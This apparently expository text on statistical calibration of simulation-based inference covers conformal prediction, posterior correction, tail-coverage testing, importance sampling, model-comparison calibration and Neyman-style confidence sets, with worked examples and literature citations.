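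Conformal prediction no longer guarantees coverage if the real data come from a different distribution than the calibration simulations. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to cases where the analyst knows how the two distributions differ. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the standard version of this extension allows the frequencies of observations to differ but assumes that the distribution of the unknown quantity given the observation stays the same.

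A telescope that records only bright objects is an example. The selection depends only on the data, so the posterior for any recorded object is unchanged. Each calibration pair gets the weight

w(y) = (density of y among real data) / (density of y among simulations)

and the threshold is the smallest value t for which scores of at most t make up at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the real observation. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, as *JAWS* (2022) describes.

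If an instrument in the running example recorded only datasets with y above 2, the prior-only estimator's usual 90% interval would contain the truth only 67% of the time. Datasets with y below 2 get a weight of zero, which leaves about 79 of the 999 calibration pairs. Using only these pairs restores the guarantee, but coverage then varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. If the simulator is fast, a better option is to simulate more datasets and keep those that the instrument would have recorded.

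A change of prior breaks the standard assumption because it changes the posterior at every observation. But the theory also allows weights that depend on the parameter. If the simulator stays the same, the correct weight for each pair is the ratio of the new prior density to the old one at θ, which the analyst can compute exactly. Each candidate θ then has its own weight and threshold, so the analyst has to check the candidates one by one.

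Weighting does not help when the simulator is wrong in an unknown way. The analyst would need to know how the joint distribution of real parameters and data differs from the simulated one, and real data rarely come with their true parameters.

### Correcting the posterior itself

Conformal prediction produces a region but not the probabilities within it, which a scientist needs to calculate the expected loss of a decision or pass uncertainty on to a later analysis. Several methods therefore try to correct the estimator's draws.

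Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*, extend one such method, which moves and rescales the draws from an approximate posterior:

f(θ) = A(θ − m(y)) + m(y) + b

Here m(y) is the mean of the draws at y, A changes their spread and b shifts them. The analyst simulates pairs (θ*, y), takes draws from the approximate posterior at each y, and chooses A and b to maximize the average energy score:

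½ E‖u − u′‖ − E‖u − θ*‖

where u and u′ are independent transformed draws. The second term rewards draws close to the true parameter, and the first prevents them from all collapsing to one point. On average, the true posterior scores higher than any other distribution.

With enough simulations, this method turns the narrow estimator into the exact posterior by setting A = 2 and b = 0. It also corrects the shifted estimator exactly by moving its draws down by 0.35, whereas conformal prediction could only make the interval longer. It cannot help the prior-only estimator, because the transformation depends on the data only through the mean of the draws, which is the same at every y.

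A single shift and scale may be too simple if the error varies across parameter space. Bretherton and colleagues add polynomial terms in θ to handle this. They also propose applying the correction repeatedly when the first approximation is far from the true parameter. More flexible corrections can overfit. In one of their examples, polynomials above first order worsened the score on separate test simulations, although the score on the training simulations kept improving.

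Other methods adjust the cumulative distribution of each parameter separately. Bretherton and colleagues note that these methods typically need more than 10,000 simulations. They can also fail when the true parameter lies so far into the tail of the estimated posterior that its cumulative probability is numerically 0 or 1, because the adjusted draws then become infinite.

None of these corrections has a coverage guarantee like that of conformal prediction. Bretherton and colleagues say that their adjusted posteriors "are not guaranteed to be calibrated in practice" and recommend checking coverage afterwards, preferably on separate test simulations. The analyst can also correct the posterior first and then use its density as the score for conformal prediction. This requires calibration pairs that were not used to train the network or fit the correction. The resulting regions have the guaranteed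 expected coverage even if the correction failed. The corrected draws can still be used for other calculations, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

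## Errors in the tails and the number of simulations needed

An estimator's 90% regions can be accurate while its 99.9% regions are far too small. An estimator can also be accurate at almost every observation and badly wrong at a few unusual ones. A random sample of simulated pairs contains little evidence about either fault, so coverage tests and conformal thresholds can easily miss both.

### Rare observations

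An amortized network trains on few examples that resemble an unusual observation, so its errors tend to be larger for such observations. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) compares four test observations, one of which was further from the center of the data than all but 0.12% of the two million training observations. The sampler's acceptance rate was lowest for this observation in every model tested, although this observation had the widest posterior of the four. A coverage test with 1,000 random pairs would include about one observation that far out.

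Averaging dilutes such errors. Suppose an estimator is exact on 99% of simulated data and has coverage c on the remaining 1%. At the 90% level, its expected coverage is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × c

Even if the regions for the unusual data never contain the true parameter, expected coverage falls only to 89.1%. At any credibility level, these data can shift expected coverage by at most one percentage point.

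### How many tests it takes

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so if n tests produce no misses, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that a 99.9% region misses at most 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss.

An exact estimator would usually fail this standard, because its 99.9% region misses three times in 3,000 tests on average and has only a 5% chance of no misses. A tester who accepts a miss rate of up to 0.2% needs about 10,000 tests to give an exact estimator an 80% chance of passing.

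To detect a miss rate of p₁ when the correct rate is p₀, with a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the tester needs about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 8,000 tests by this formula, and closer to 9,000 when we use exact probabilities for such small counts.

The table applies the calculation to estimators that are wrong on only 1% of observations. One has half the correct standard deviation there, like the narrow estimator in the running example, and the other misses the true parameter every time. (The 270 comes from exact probabilities.)

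| Fault on 1% of observations | Miss rate, 90% regions | Tests needed | Miss rate, 99.9% regions | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 0.1% | – |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 10.3% | 58,000 | 0.2% | 8,000 |
| Always misses | 10.9% | 7,000 | 1.1% | 270 |

Overconfidence at rare observations is easier to detect at high credibility levels, because correct regions produce few misses there and the extra ones stand out. But a miss could come from a rare observation or from an estimator whose tails are too thin at every observation, so the tester should look at the data that produced each miss.

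Recent papers use very different numbers of test simulations. *TILING I* (2026), which reconstructs the early universe, uses 100 and *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses 200, while Hough and Bloom use nearly 5,000. If a 99.9% region missed the true value 1% of the time, ten times too often, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no misses in 100 tests.

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five sigma, which means a one-sided probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, 2026). Certifying such a claim by direct counting takes about ten million tests without a miss. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), measuring a probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p simulations, or 350 million at five sigma.

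### Why common summaries hide tail errors

In a 20-bin histogram of density ranks, all credibility levels above 95% share one bar, so a true parameter just outside the 95% region counts the same as one far outside the 99.99% region.

Summaries based on area are even less sensitive to errors in the tails. Suppose coverage is exact up to the 99% level, but the remaining 1% of true parameters fall outside every larger region. The 99.9% region then misses the true parameter ten times as often as it should, yet the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal is only 0.00005. With 1,000 tests, sampling noise alone produces an area of about 0.01.

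Some cosmologists stretch the axes so that the one-, two- and three-sigma levels are evenly spaced, as in *Tracing the Cosmic Origins* (2026). This makes tail errors easier to see but adds no data. *Fast and Credible Likelihood-Free Cosmology with Truncated Marginal Neural Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows such a plot with 1,000 tests, in which an exact three-sigma region would miss about 2.7 times. (The paper gives the three-sigma level as 99.97%, but the correct figure is 99.73%.)

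The number of posterior draws per test also limits how far into the tails the tester can check. With 100 draws from an exact posterior, the true parameter has a lower density than all of them in about 1% of tests. In those tests, the tester cannot tell whether it is just outside the 99% region or far beyond the 99.99% region. Checking the 99.9% level takes at least 999 draws per test, and checking five sigma takes about 3.5 million. To save computation, the tester can start with 100 draws and take more only when the true parameter has a lower density than nearly all of them.

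### Importance sampling toward the tail

The tester can deliberately simulate more of the cases in which misses are likely and give each one a smaller weight. If the tester draws parameters from p̃(θ) instead of the prior, the estimated miss rate is

(1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1(missᵢ), with wᵢ = p(θᵢ) / p̃(θᵢ)

The tester can compute these weights exactly, as with a change of prior in conformal prediction.

Choosing the parameters helps most with rare observations. It helps less when the true parameter is far in the tail of its own posterior, because that usually also requires unusual noise. In the running example, let ε = y − θ be the noise. The true parameter is more than five posterior standard deviations above the posterior mean when (θ − ε)/√2 > 5. The table shows how many simulations it takes to estimate the probability of this event to within 10%.

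| Sampling method | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 350 million |
| Draw θ from N(2.36, 1) | 4 million |
| Draw θ from N(3.54, 1) and ε from N(−3.54, 1) | 570 |

The largest reduction in the number of simulations requires controlling the simulator's random inputs and knowing where the misses occur. We could choose these distributions because the running example has an exact solution.

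In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models fail on school mathematics problems made from templates with varying names and numbers. Over ten rounds, their method shifted sampling toward the values that appeared most often in failures. In one template, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

In the best case, the method reduced the number of problems needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by a factor of 156 compared with uniform sampling. Most reductions were by a factor of between 1 and 20, and there was almost no reduction for a template on which a model's failures were spread out and occurred 2.6% of the time. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues used a reference failure rate, which a tester would not normally know, to select settings whose intervals had the right coverage.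 The method also needs some failures to learn from. When a million samples contained no failures, Kim and colleagues could only report an upper limit on the failure rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, from a 99% interval.

All these methods assume that the new distribution covers every place where misses occur. In an example from *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a competing method found only two of three separate failure regions and gave a biased failure probability. A common precaution, used in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), is to include some ordinary simulations. If they make up a share λ of the sampling distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ. But if λ is 10% and the overlooked region has a probability of one in a million, almost certainly none of 10,000 simulations will land in it.

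Physicists who can compute the likelihood can also reweight experiments simulated at one parameter value for use at another. *An importance sampling method for Feldman-Cousins confidence intervals* (Berns, 2023) tests this in a simplified neutrino analysis, simulating 10,000 experiments at each of 16 values and reusing all of them for every value. This gave usable five-sigma thresholds, whereas the standard method gave only lower limits from four sigma upward. Berns cannot guarantee the same gain when the model has additional unknown parameters. With a learned likelihood, errors in the network would also distort the weights.

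Nested sampling approaches the tail in steps. In *Nested sampling for frequentist computation*, Fowlie, Hoof and Handley (2021) start with a few hundred or a thousand simulated datasets. They repeatedly replace the dataset that has the least extreme test statistic with a new one whose statistic is more extreme. With m datasets, each replacement reduces the remaining tail probability by a factor of about e^(−1/m), so 1,000 datasets reach five sigma after about 15,000 replacements.

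In a simplified Higgs search, the method reached 6.5 sigma with about three million evaluations of the test statistic, compared with about 10¹¹ for direct simulation at similar precision. It assumes that the tester can generate datasets whose test statistic exceeds a given threshold, which usually requires control over the simulator's random inputs. It can also miss a separate tail region if it starts with too few datasets.

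### Restricting the parameter range

A tester who cares about one unusual observation can limit the simulations to parameter values that could plausibly have produced it. If these values cover a tenth of the range of each of four parameters, and the prior is uniform, simulations that resemble the observation become about 10,000 times more common. The tester has to cut off the estimator's posterior at the same limits so that the priors match.

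This approach assumes that the excluded parameters have negligible posterior probability. *SICRET* (2022), an analysis method for exploding stars, keeps a box around the estimated 99.99% region. The narrow estimator's 99.99% region contains only 95% of the true posterior, and a test restricted to that region could not detect the missing 5%. A wider box is safer but saves fewer simulations. Posterior SBC has a similar weakness.

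### Tail-weighted statistics

The tester can also give tail errors more weight by using the Anderson–Darling statistic, which divides the squared gap between F(z) and z by z(1 − z) before averaging. A gap at z = 0.001 then counts about 250 times as much as the same gap at z = 0.5. The tester has to choose the weighting before seeing the results. The weighting also cannot make up for missing data, since only about one rank in 1,000 tests falls below z = 0.001.

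Weather forecasters have a related problem, because a forecast can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable for extreme events, as *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separates two checks, one of how often an extreme event occurs and one of how severe it is when it does. For a posterior estimator, the tester can

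1. choose a high parameter value t,
2. compare the number of true parameters above t with the number the estimator predicts,
3. for those above t, check their ranks within the part of the estimated posterior above t.

In the running example with t = 3, the true parameter exceeds t in about 13 of 10,000 tests, but the narrow estimator predicts 0.7. The prior-only estimator passes both checks and also passes the rank tests.

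### Extrapolation

Extrapolation uses moderately rare simulations to estimate the frequency of much rarer ones. Extreme value theory gives a formula for the tail of many distributions above a high threshold u:

P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) · (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and γ sets its shape. When γ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) states the central assumption that the tail approaches this form as u rises.

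For a coverage test, the tester can take X = −log f, where f is the share of the estimator's probability that lies where its density is lower than at the true parameter. For an exact estimator, f is uniform, so γ = 0 and σ = 1. The narrow estimator also has γ = 0, but σ approaches 4 far into the tail. The tester still needs enough posterior draws to measure small values of f.

Extrapolation is very sensitive to γ. Suppose 10,000 tests leave 100 values above the 99% threshold, and the fit with γ = 0 puts a value x at five sigma. With 100 values, the standard error of γ is about 0.1. Changing γ to 0.1 while keeping σ fixed makes the estimated probability 27 times larger, which lowers the significance to 4.3 sigma. The climate study *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) fixes γ at zero for stability, which replaces this uncertainty with an assumption.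 If γ is negative, the fitted tail ends at a finite value, and anything beyond it gets a probability of zero.

In particle physics, theory sometimes suggests the shape of the tail. In *Estimating Large Global Significances with a New Monte Carlo Extrapolation Method*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a chi-square curve to the tail of 359,758 simulated searches for a new particle. The curve gave a probability of 2.89 × 10⁻⁵ for an excess as large as the observed one. Direct counting gave 2.50 × 10⁻⁵, but from only nine simulations, which were also used in the fit. In a second search, none of 272,443 simulations reached the observed value. The curve gave 1.58 × 10⁻¹¹ and another extrapolation method gave 6.16 × 10⁻¹², but there were no simulations near that level to check either result.

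Using standard large-sample formulas is also extrapolation. *Light Dark Matter Discovery Potential and Model Selection at LDMX* (2026) uses simulated experiments because these formulas are not always valid for its analysis, but to save computation it returns to the formulas above five sigma, where errors are hardest to detect. Fowlie and colleagues found that a nominal five-sigma threshold for one test was actually at about 5.3 sigma. That error was conservative, but errors in the other direction are also possible.

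Learned test statistics make extrapolation harder to justify. A widely used method by Gross and Vitells needs only about 100 simulated experiments to correct for searching at many possible particle masses, but it assumes that the test statistic behaves like a Gaussian or chi-square process as the mass varies. Grosso and colleagues warn that many machine-learned statistics do not satisfy this assumption. When it fails, physicists have to run the whole analysis on simulated experiments, which takes a lot of computation if each one requires retraining the network.

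## Calibration when the hypotheses are a short list of models

Scientists often want to know which of several simulators produced their data, not just which parameter values. The answer is a probability for each model. A tester can check these probabilities on simulated data, where the true model is known.

### Model comparison as classification

Each candidate model M_j has its own parameters, prior and simulator, and therefore its own evidence, p(y | M_j). The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidence, and multiplying it by their prior odds gives their posterior odds.

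A classifier can learn the posterior odds without anyone computing the evidence, and it is amortized. To train one, the analyst

1. draws a model from the prior over models,
2. draws parameters from that model's prior and simulates a dataset,
3. keeps the dataset and the model's label,
4. repeats this many times and trains a network to predict the label from the data, using the log loss.

The best possible network returns the posterior model probabilities, p(M_j | y). Dividing the ratio of two outputs by the prior odds gives the Bayes factor.

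*Amortized Bayesian Model Comparison with Evidential Deep Learning* (Radev, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two models of coin tosses with known Bayes factors. One model gives every probability of heads the same prior density, while the other concentrates its prior near a fair coin. If 50 of 100 tosses are heads, the second model's evidence is about five times higher, because the first gives more probability to other outcomes. The network's Bayes factors closely matched the exact ones, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

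Later papers extended the approach. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) adapts it to hierarchical models, in which, for example, each person in a study has their own parameters drawn from a group distribution. It notes that amortization makes calibration very easy to check. *Evidence Networks* (2023) proposes losses that train a network to estimate a function of the Bayes factor directly, and reports that this is more accurate and scales better than neural density estimation. For two models with equal priors, one such loss is e^(−f/2) when M₁ produced the data and e^(f/2) when M₀ did, where f is the network's output. The average loss is lowest when f is the logarithm of the Bayes factor for M₁ over M₀.

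An analyst who already has a posterior and a likelihood estimator for each model can instead rearrange Bayes' rule, as Kühmichel and colleagues describe:

log p(y | M) = log p(y | θ, M) + log p(θ | M) − log p(θ | y, M)

The right-hand side should be the same for every θ, so if it varies, at least one of the networks is wrong. In the running example at y = 2, the true evidence is 0.10. Using the narrow estimator's posterior with the exact likelihood gives 0.05 at θ = 1 and 1.04 at θ = 2.

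### Calibration for a list of models

Posterior model probabilities are calibrated if each model generated a fraction p of the simulated datasets for which it gets probability p. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024), which compares four models of decision-making, calls calibration a key concern for learned model comparison.

To check it, the tester draws a reliability diagram. This involves sorting fresh simulated datasets into bins by the stated probability and plotting, for each bin, the share that the model really produced against the average stated probability. A calibrated network's points lie near the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot in one number:

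ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share true in bin b − average probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of datasets in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a single observation y comes from N(0, 1) under M₀ and from N(1, 1) under M₁, and the two models are equally likely beforehand. The exact log odds for M₁ are y − 1/2. At y = 1.97, this gives M₁ a probability of 81%. A scorer (any program that assigns probabilities to the candidates) that doubles the log odds gives 95%. It assigns at least 95% to one of the models for 19% of datasets, whereas the exact probability is that high for only 0.8%.

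The table compares the exact probabilities with this scorer and with one that always returns 50%. Confidence is the probability of the favored model.

| Scorer | Favored model correct | Average confidence | Calibration error | Average probability of M₁ | Average Bayes factor for M₀ when M₁ is true | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 69% | 69% | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Doubled log odds | 69% | 80% | 10 points | 50% | 2.72 | 0.64 |
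| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.69 |

The scorer that always returns 50% is perfectly calibrated, like the posterior estimator that returns the prior. But the overconfident scorer has a lower log loss because it correctly identifies the model the data favor.

The ECE depends on the width of the bins. If they are too wide, opposite errors cancel. For example, with a single bin for the probability of M₁, the overconfident scorer has an ECE of zero, because its probabilities are too high when the data favor M₁ and too low when they favor M₀. If the bins are too narrow, each contains few datasets, and sampling noise raises the ECE because the formula takes absolute values. With 200 test datasets and ten equally filled bins, the ECE for the favored model averages about 13 percentage points for the overconfident scorer and 8 for the exact probabilities, so an ECE of 8 points could come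 from a perfect network.

To find out how large the ECE gets by chance, the tester can draw new labels from the stated probabilities, recompute the ECE and repeat this many times. Comparing average confidence with accuracy also helps, and it needs no bins. For the overconfident scorer, the two differ by more than three standard errors with 200 datasets. With a fast simulator, the simplest solution is to test on thousands of datasets.

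With more than two models, testers often check only the probability of the favored one. *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* (Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner, 2025) describes this check and an alternative, which tests each model against all the others. The first check can pass when the second fails. Suppose a network returns 60%, 30% and 10% for three models when the correct values are 60%, 10% and 30%. The probability of its top choice is calibrated, but the other two are wrong.

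Checking only the top choice can also hide a bias toward one model. Suppose a network gives its top choice a probability of 70%, but the correct probability is 80% when that choice is M₁ and 60% when it is M₀. The errors cancel if both cases are equally common. Separate diagrams for each model would reveal both problems. Checking the whole list of probabilities at once is a stronger test, but it takes far more simulations because few datasets share nearly the same list.

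### Checks on Bayes factors

Two other checks use averages instead of bins. The first checks whether the posterior model probabilities, averaged over simulated datasets, equal the prior model probabilities, as exact ones do. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad et al., 2021) proposed testing Bayes factors this way and called the method simulation-based calibration. However, the method does not use ranks, and Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner find it generally less sensitive than rank-based SBC.

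In the example, the check would detect a scorer that triples every Bayes factor in favor of M₁, because the average probability of M₁ would be 71% instead of 50%. But it would not detect the scorer that doubles the log odds, because that scorer's average is exactly 50%.

The second is the Good check. When M₁ is true, the Bayes factor in favor of M₀ should average 1:

E[p(y | M₀) / p(y | M₁)] = ∫ p(y | M₀) dy = 1

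This is the normalization identity for learned ratios, applied to whole models. Doubling the log odds squares the Bayes factor, which raises its average to 2.72, so this check detects the overconfidence. The scorer that always returns 50% has a Bayes factor of 1 for every dataset, so it passes.

The average becomes very hard to estimate when the data separate the models well. With 20 observations per dataset instead of one, the typical Bayes factor for M₀ when M₁ is true is about 0.00005. The average is still 1, but half of it comes from about one dataset in 260,000. A tester with 1,000 simulations would almost always get an average far below 1, even for exact Bayes factors. The check's developers use tens of thousands of simulations and judge the result by eye. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner found that the check, as originally described, does not control its error rates.

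They recommend combining a calibration check with SBC on all the models together, treating the model label as one more parameter. To draw from the combined posterior, the analyst draws a label from the stated probabilities and then draws parameters from that model's posterior. The rest is ordinary SBC, with ties broken at random.

With two models and unlimited simulations, ranking the label is equivalent to checking the calibration of the model probabilities, although the calibration check is usually more sensitive when simulations are limited. The advantage of SBC is that the analyst can also rank other quantities, such as the likelihood, which catches the scorer that always returns 50%. When that scorer's drawn label differs from the true one, the true model has the higher likelihood 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a correct scorer.

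Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner advise using at least several hundred simulations to validate a new method. They tested two widely used R packages for computing Bayes factors, bridgesampling and BayesFactor, and both passed every check on every model. Some of these models had improper priors, which do not integrate to a finite number and so cannot generate test parameters. For those models, they used posterior SBC, which needs no draws from the prior.

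### When no candidate is true

Posterior model probabilities always sum to 1, even if every model on the list is wrong. If y = 10 in the example, M₁ gets a probability of 99.99%, although an observation that large would practically never come from N(1, 1). Calibration checks, like other checks on simulated data, cannot detect that every model on the list is wrong.

The probabilities can mislead even when the data look less strange. Suppose 100 observations come from N(0.5, 1), halfway between the candidates. In 77% of such datasets, one of the models gets a probability above 95%, and it is equally likely to be either one. This happens even more often with more observations. *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison* (Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner, 2022) cites earlier work that uses the term "dance of Bayes factors" for such jumps between models after only moderate changes in the data.

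#### Putting the probabilities in context

Schmitt and colleagues propose a method for estimating how much posterior model probabilities would vary between studies. They distinguish three levels of uncertainty: uncertainty about which model is correct, which the probabilities express; variation in those probabilities between datasets; and uncertainty in estimating that variation from a limited number of simulations. As an example of the second, with one observation from N(1, 1), the exact probability of M₁ averages only 60% and falls below 50% in 31% of repeats.

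Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate datasets from each model and compute the posterior model probabilities for each dataset.
2. For each true model, fit a distribution to these probabilities.
3. Compute the probabilities for the real data.
4. Mix the fitted distributions, using the real-data probabilities as weights.

The mixture predicts the model probabilities that a replication study would get. In one example, two models of 50 yes-or-no trials both give low probability to high rates of "yes", but one gives them slightly more than the other. If 35 answers are "yes", that model gets a probability of 0.999. But even when it is true, its probability averages only about 0.55, so the mean of the mixture is also about 0.55. Schmitt and colleagues describe this as a correction for overconfident model selection.

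The correction is useful here, but it does not detect that the data are unusual. It depends on the data only through the posterior model probabilities, so it would treat a typical dataset that gave a posterior probability of 0.999 the same way. It also disappears when the candidates are easy to tell apart. With 100 observations from N(1, 1), M₁ gets an average probability above 0.999999. If the real observations averaged 10, the mixture would still favor M₁ with near certainty. A direct check works better in the example with 50 trials, because even the winning model would produce 35 or more "yes" answers in only about one dataset in 23,000.

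The mixture can still show whether a result is likely to replicate. For a 1978 influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, the simplest of three epidemic models had a probability of 0.92, and the mixture was concentrated near the observed probabilities. For a recording of neural activity, a network returned probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 for three models, but the mixture predicted that a new dataset would give the first model either a high or a low probability, with the remaining probability split about evenly between the other two.

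#### Networks that can report a lack of evidence

Radev and colleagues designed their "evidential" network to distinguish cases where all the models explain the data well from cases where they all explain it badly. For each of the J models, the network returns a number αⱼ of at least 1, interpreted as the evidence for that model. Dividing αⱼ by the sum of all J numbers gives the model's probability, and dividing J by the same sum gives an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Outputs of (5, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1) both give three equal probabilities, but the uncertainty is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

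The log loss depends only on the ratios of these numbers, so it does not determine their total. Radev and colleagues therefore add a penalty with weight λ that pushes the evidence for the wrong models toward 1.

They tested this on six models of decision-making by adding a constant delay to every reaction time in the simulated data. Without the penalty, the uncertainty stayed at zero even for a delay of ten seconds. With it, the uncertainty rose with the delay and reached its maximum at around four seconds.

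But the penalty makes calibration worse. With 300 trials per dataset, the unpenalized network was very well calibrated, while the penalized ones became more underconfident as λ rose. This happens because the penalty shifts the minimum of the loss away from the true probability. With two models and λ = 1, if a model's true probability is 90%, the penalized loss is lowest when the network returns 82%. An analyst could train both networks and use the unpenalized one for the probabilities and the penalized one only as a warning.

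The penalized network never trains on implausible data, so it may not give the warning of high uncertainty for every kind of mismatch. A long delay added to every reaction time is a large and simple mismatch.

#### Looking for unusual data

Another approach is to check whether the real data resemble the simulations. Kühmichel and colleagues describe doing this with the summaries a network learns, for example by measuring how many standard deviations the summary of the real data is from the average simulated one.

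For model comparison, the tester should measure this distance separately for each candidate. In the example with 100 observations from N(0.5, 1), suppose the summary is the sample mean. Summaries from the two candidates cluster tightly around 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 looks typical because it is at the center of the pooled simulations, but it is five standard deviations from the center of either cluster.

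Analysts can also add realistic faults to the training data. *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026), which compares two models for each participant in a study, trains an ensemble of networks on data that include simulated contaminated responses, and reports that this made the comparisons more reliable. It also compares the average model probabilities with how well each model reproduces the observed data, which can reveal when the more probable model fits badly.

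Adding a broad candidate can reveal some of the cases in which the original models are wrong. Suppose the third model is N(θ, 1), with θ drawn from N(0, 1). With 100 observations averaging 0.5, this model gets a probability of about 99.99%, correctly indicating that neither original candidate fits. But if the observations average 10, it also gets nearly all the probability, although 10 is about ten standard deviations from the center of its predictions. The analyst can only add alternatives that someone has thought of and can simulate.

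## Calibration without a known prior or a correct simulator

In the checks described so far, the tester draws parameters or models from an agreed prior and simulates data from them. Scientists often disagree about the prior, and no simulator is exactly right. An estimator can therefore pass these checks and still give misleading answers on real data.

### How coverage depends on the prior

In the running example, the exact posterior's 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.16. Its frequentist coverage falls quickly as the true parameter moves away from zero.

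| True θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 98% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

Coverage averages 90% when θ is drawn from the N(0, 1) prior. If the real parameters had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the average would be 70%, even though the estimator computes its posterior exactly. An average over the prior also means little to a physicist measuring a constant of nature, because the constant has only one value.

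The effect can be severe with neural estimators. In *Simulator-Based Inference with WALDO*, Masserano, Dorigo and colleagues (2022) trained a normalizing flow on 100,000 simulations to estimate the common center of two overlapping Gaussian clouds. The flow's 95% regions had roughly the right coverage near the center of the prior, but only 0 to 10% coverage far from it.

The cosmology paper *Coverage is not enough* tests estimators at a single value of f_NL, a parameter that measures how far the density fluctuations of the early universe depart from a normal distribution. The researchers trained ratio estimators on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300, and the estimators passed SBC and TARP on another 200. They then analyzed 1,000 simulations with f_NL = 0, using both the estimators and, for comparison, a conventional Gaussian likelihood. The table shows how often the intervals contained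 the true value.

| Data | Neural, 68% | Neural, 95% | Gaussian, 68% | Gaussian, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum (clustering at each scale) | 58% | 93% | 71% | 97% |
| Bispectrum (three-point clustering) | 60% | 95% | 72% | 99% |
| Both spectra | 62% | 96% | 71% | 97% |
| Wavelet coefficients | 59% | 91% | 70% | 97% |
| All three | 60% | 91% | 73% | 98% |

The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points at the 68% level, so sampling noise does not explain the shortfall in neural coverage there. An exact posterior need not have 68% coverage at a single parameter value, so the Gaussian analysis is a useful benchmark. The benchmark is most reliable for the power spectrum, the only data that passed all six normality tests.

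SBC and TARP may have missed the shortfall because they average over all values of f_NL, and coverage may be better at other values. They also had little power, because with 200 simulations the standard error at the 68% level is 3.3 percentage points.

Combining the two spectra should usually narrow the posterior. With the Gaussian likelihood, the combined posterior was at least as narrow as both separate ones in 84% of simulations, but with the neural estimator this happened in only 7%. Despite the extra width, the combined 68% intervals contained the true value only 62% of the time.

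### Setting a cutoff at every parameter value

A classical method, the Neyman construction, gives regions with the right coverage at every parameter value. For each candidate θ, the analyst tests whether the observation would be unusual if θ were true, and the region contains every θ that passes. The usual way to set the cutoffs is to run a separate batch of simulations at each θ on a fine grid, which takes too many simulations when there are several parameters. Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference*, replace these batches with a regression. For a 90% region, the analyst

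1. chooses a statistic λ(y; θ) that is higher when θ fits y better, such as a network's estimated posterior density,
2. draws parameters from across the whole range of interest, simulates a dataset from each and computes the statistic at the true parameter,
3. uses quantile regression to estimate, for each θ, the cutoff c(θ) that the statistic falls below 10% of the time,
4. reports all θ with λ(y_o; θ) ≥ c(θ) for the real observation y_o.

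The region contains the true parameter exactly when the statistic at that parameter reaches its cutoff. With correct cutoffs, this happens 90% of the time at every θ, whatever prior the analyst used to train the network and however inaccurate the network is. (Papers on this method often call this "conditional coverage", meaning conditional on θ rather than on the data.)

In the running example, ranking by the exact posterior density is the same as ranking by the distance between θ and y/2. The largest distance allowed is 0.82 at θ = 0 and 2.14 at θ = 3. The table compares the resulting intervals with the posterior's own interval and with y ± 1.64, the standard interval that ignores the prior. The noisy estimator has half the correct standard deviation, and irrelevant features of each dataset add a random error with variance 3/8 to its mean. The table lists its intervals for datasets where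 that error is zero.

| Method | Interval, y = 0 | Interval, y = 4 | Coverage at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior interval | −1.16 to 1.16 | 0.84 to 3.16 | 25% |
| Standard interval | −1.64 to 1.64 | 2.36 to 5.64 | 90% |
| Neyman, exact posterior | −1.28 to 1.28 | 0.90 to 5.28 | 90% |
| Neyman, narrow estimator | −1.28 to 1.28 | 0.90 to 5.28 | 90% |
| Neyman, noisy estimator | −2.03 to 2.03 | 0.61 to 6.03 | 90% |
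| Neyman, prior-only estimator | Whole line | Whole line | 100% |

A bad network therefore widens the confidence sets without reducing their coverage. The narrow estimator does not widen them, because it orders the datasets at each θ as the exact posterior does. The prior-only estimator gives every dataset the same density at a given θ, so the test can never reject any θ.

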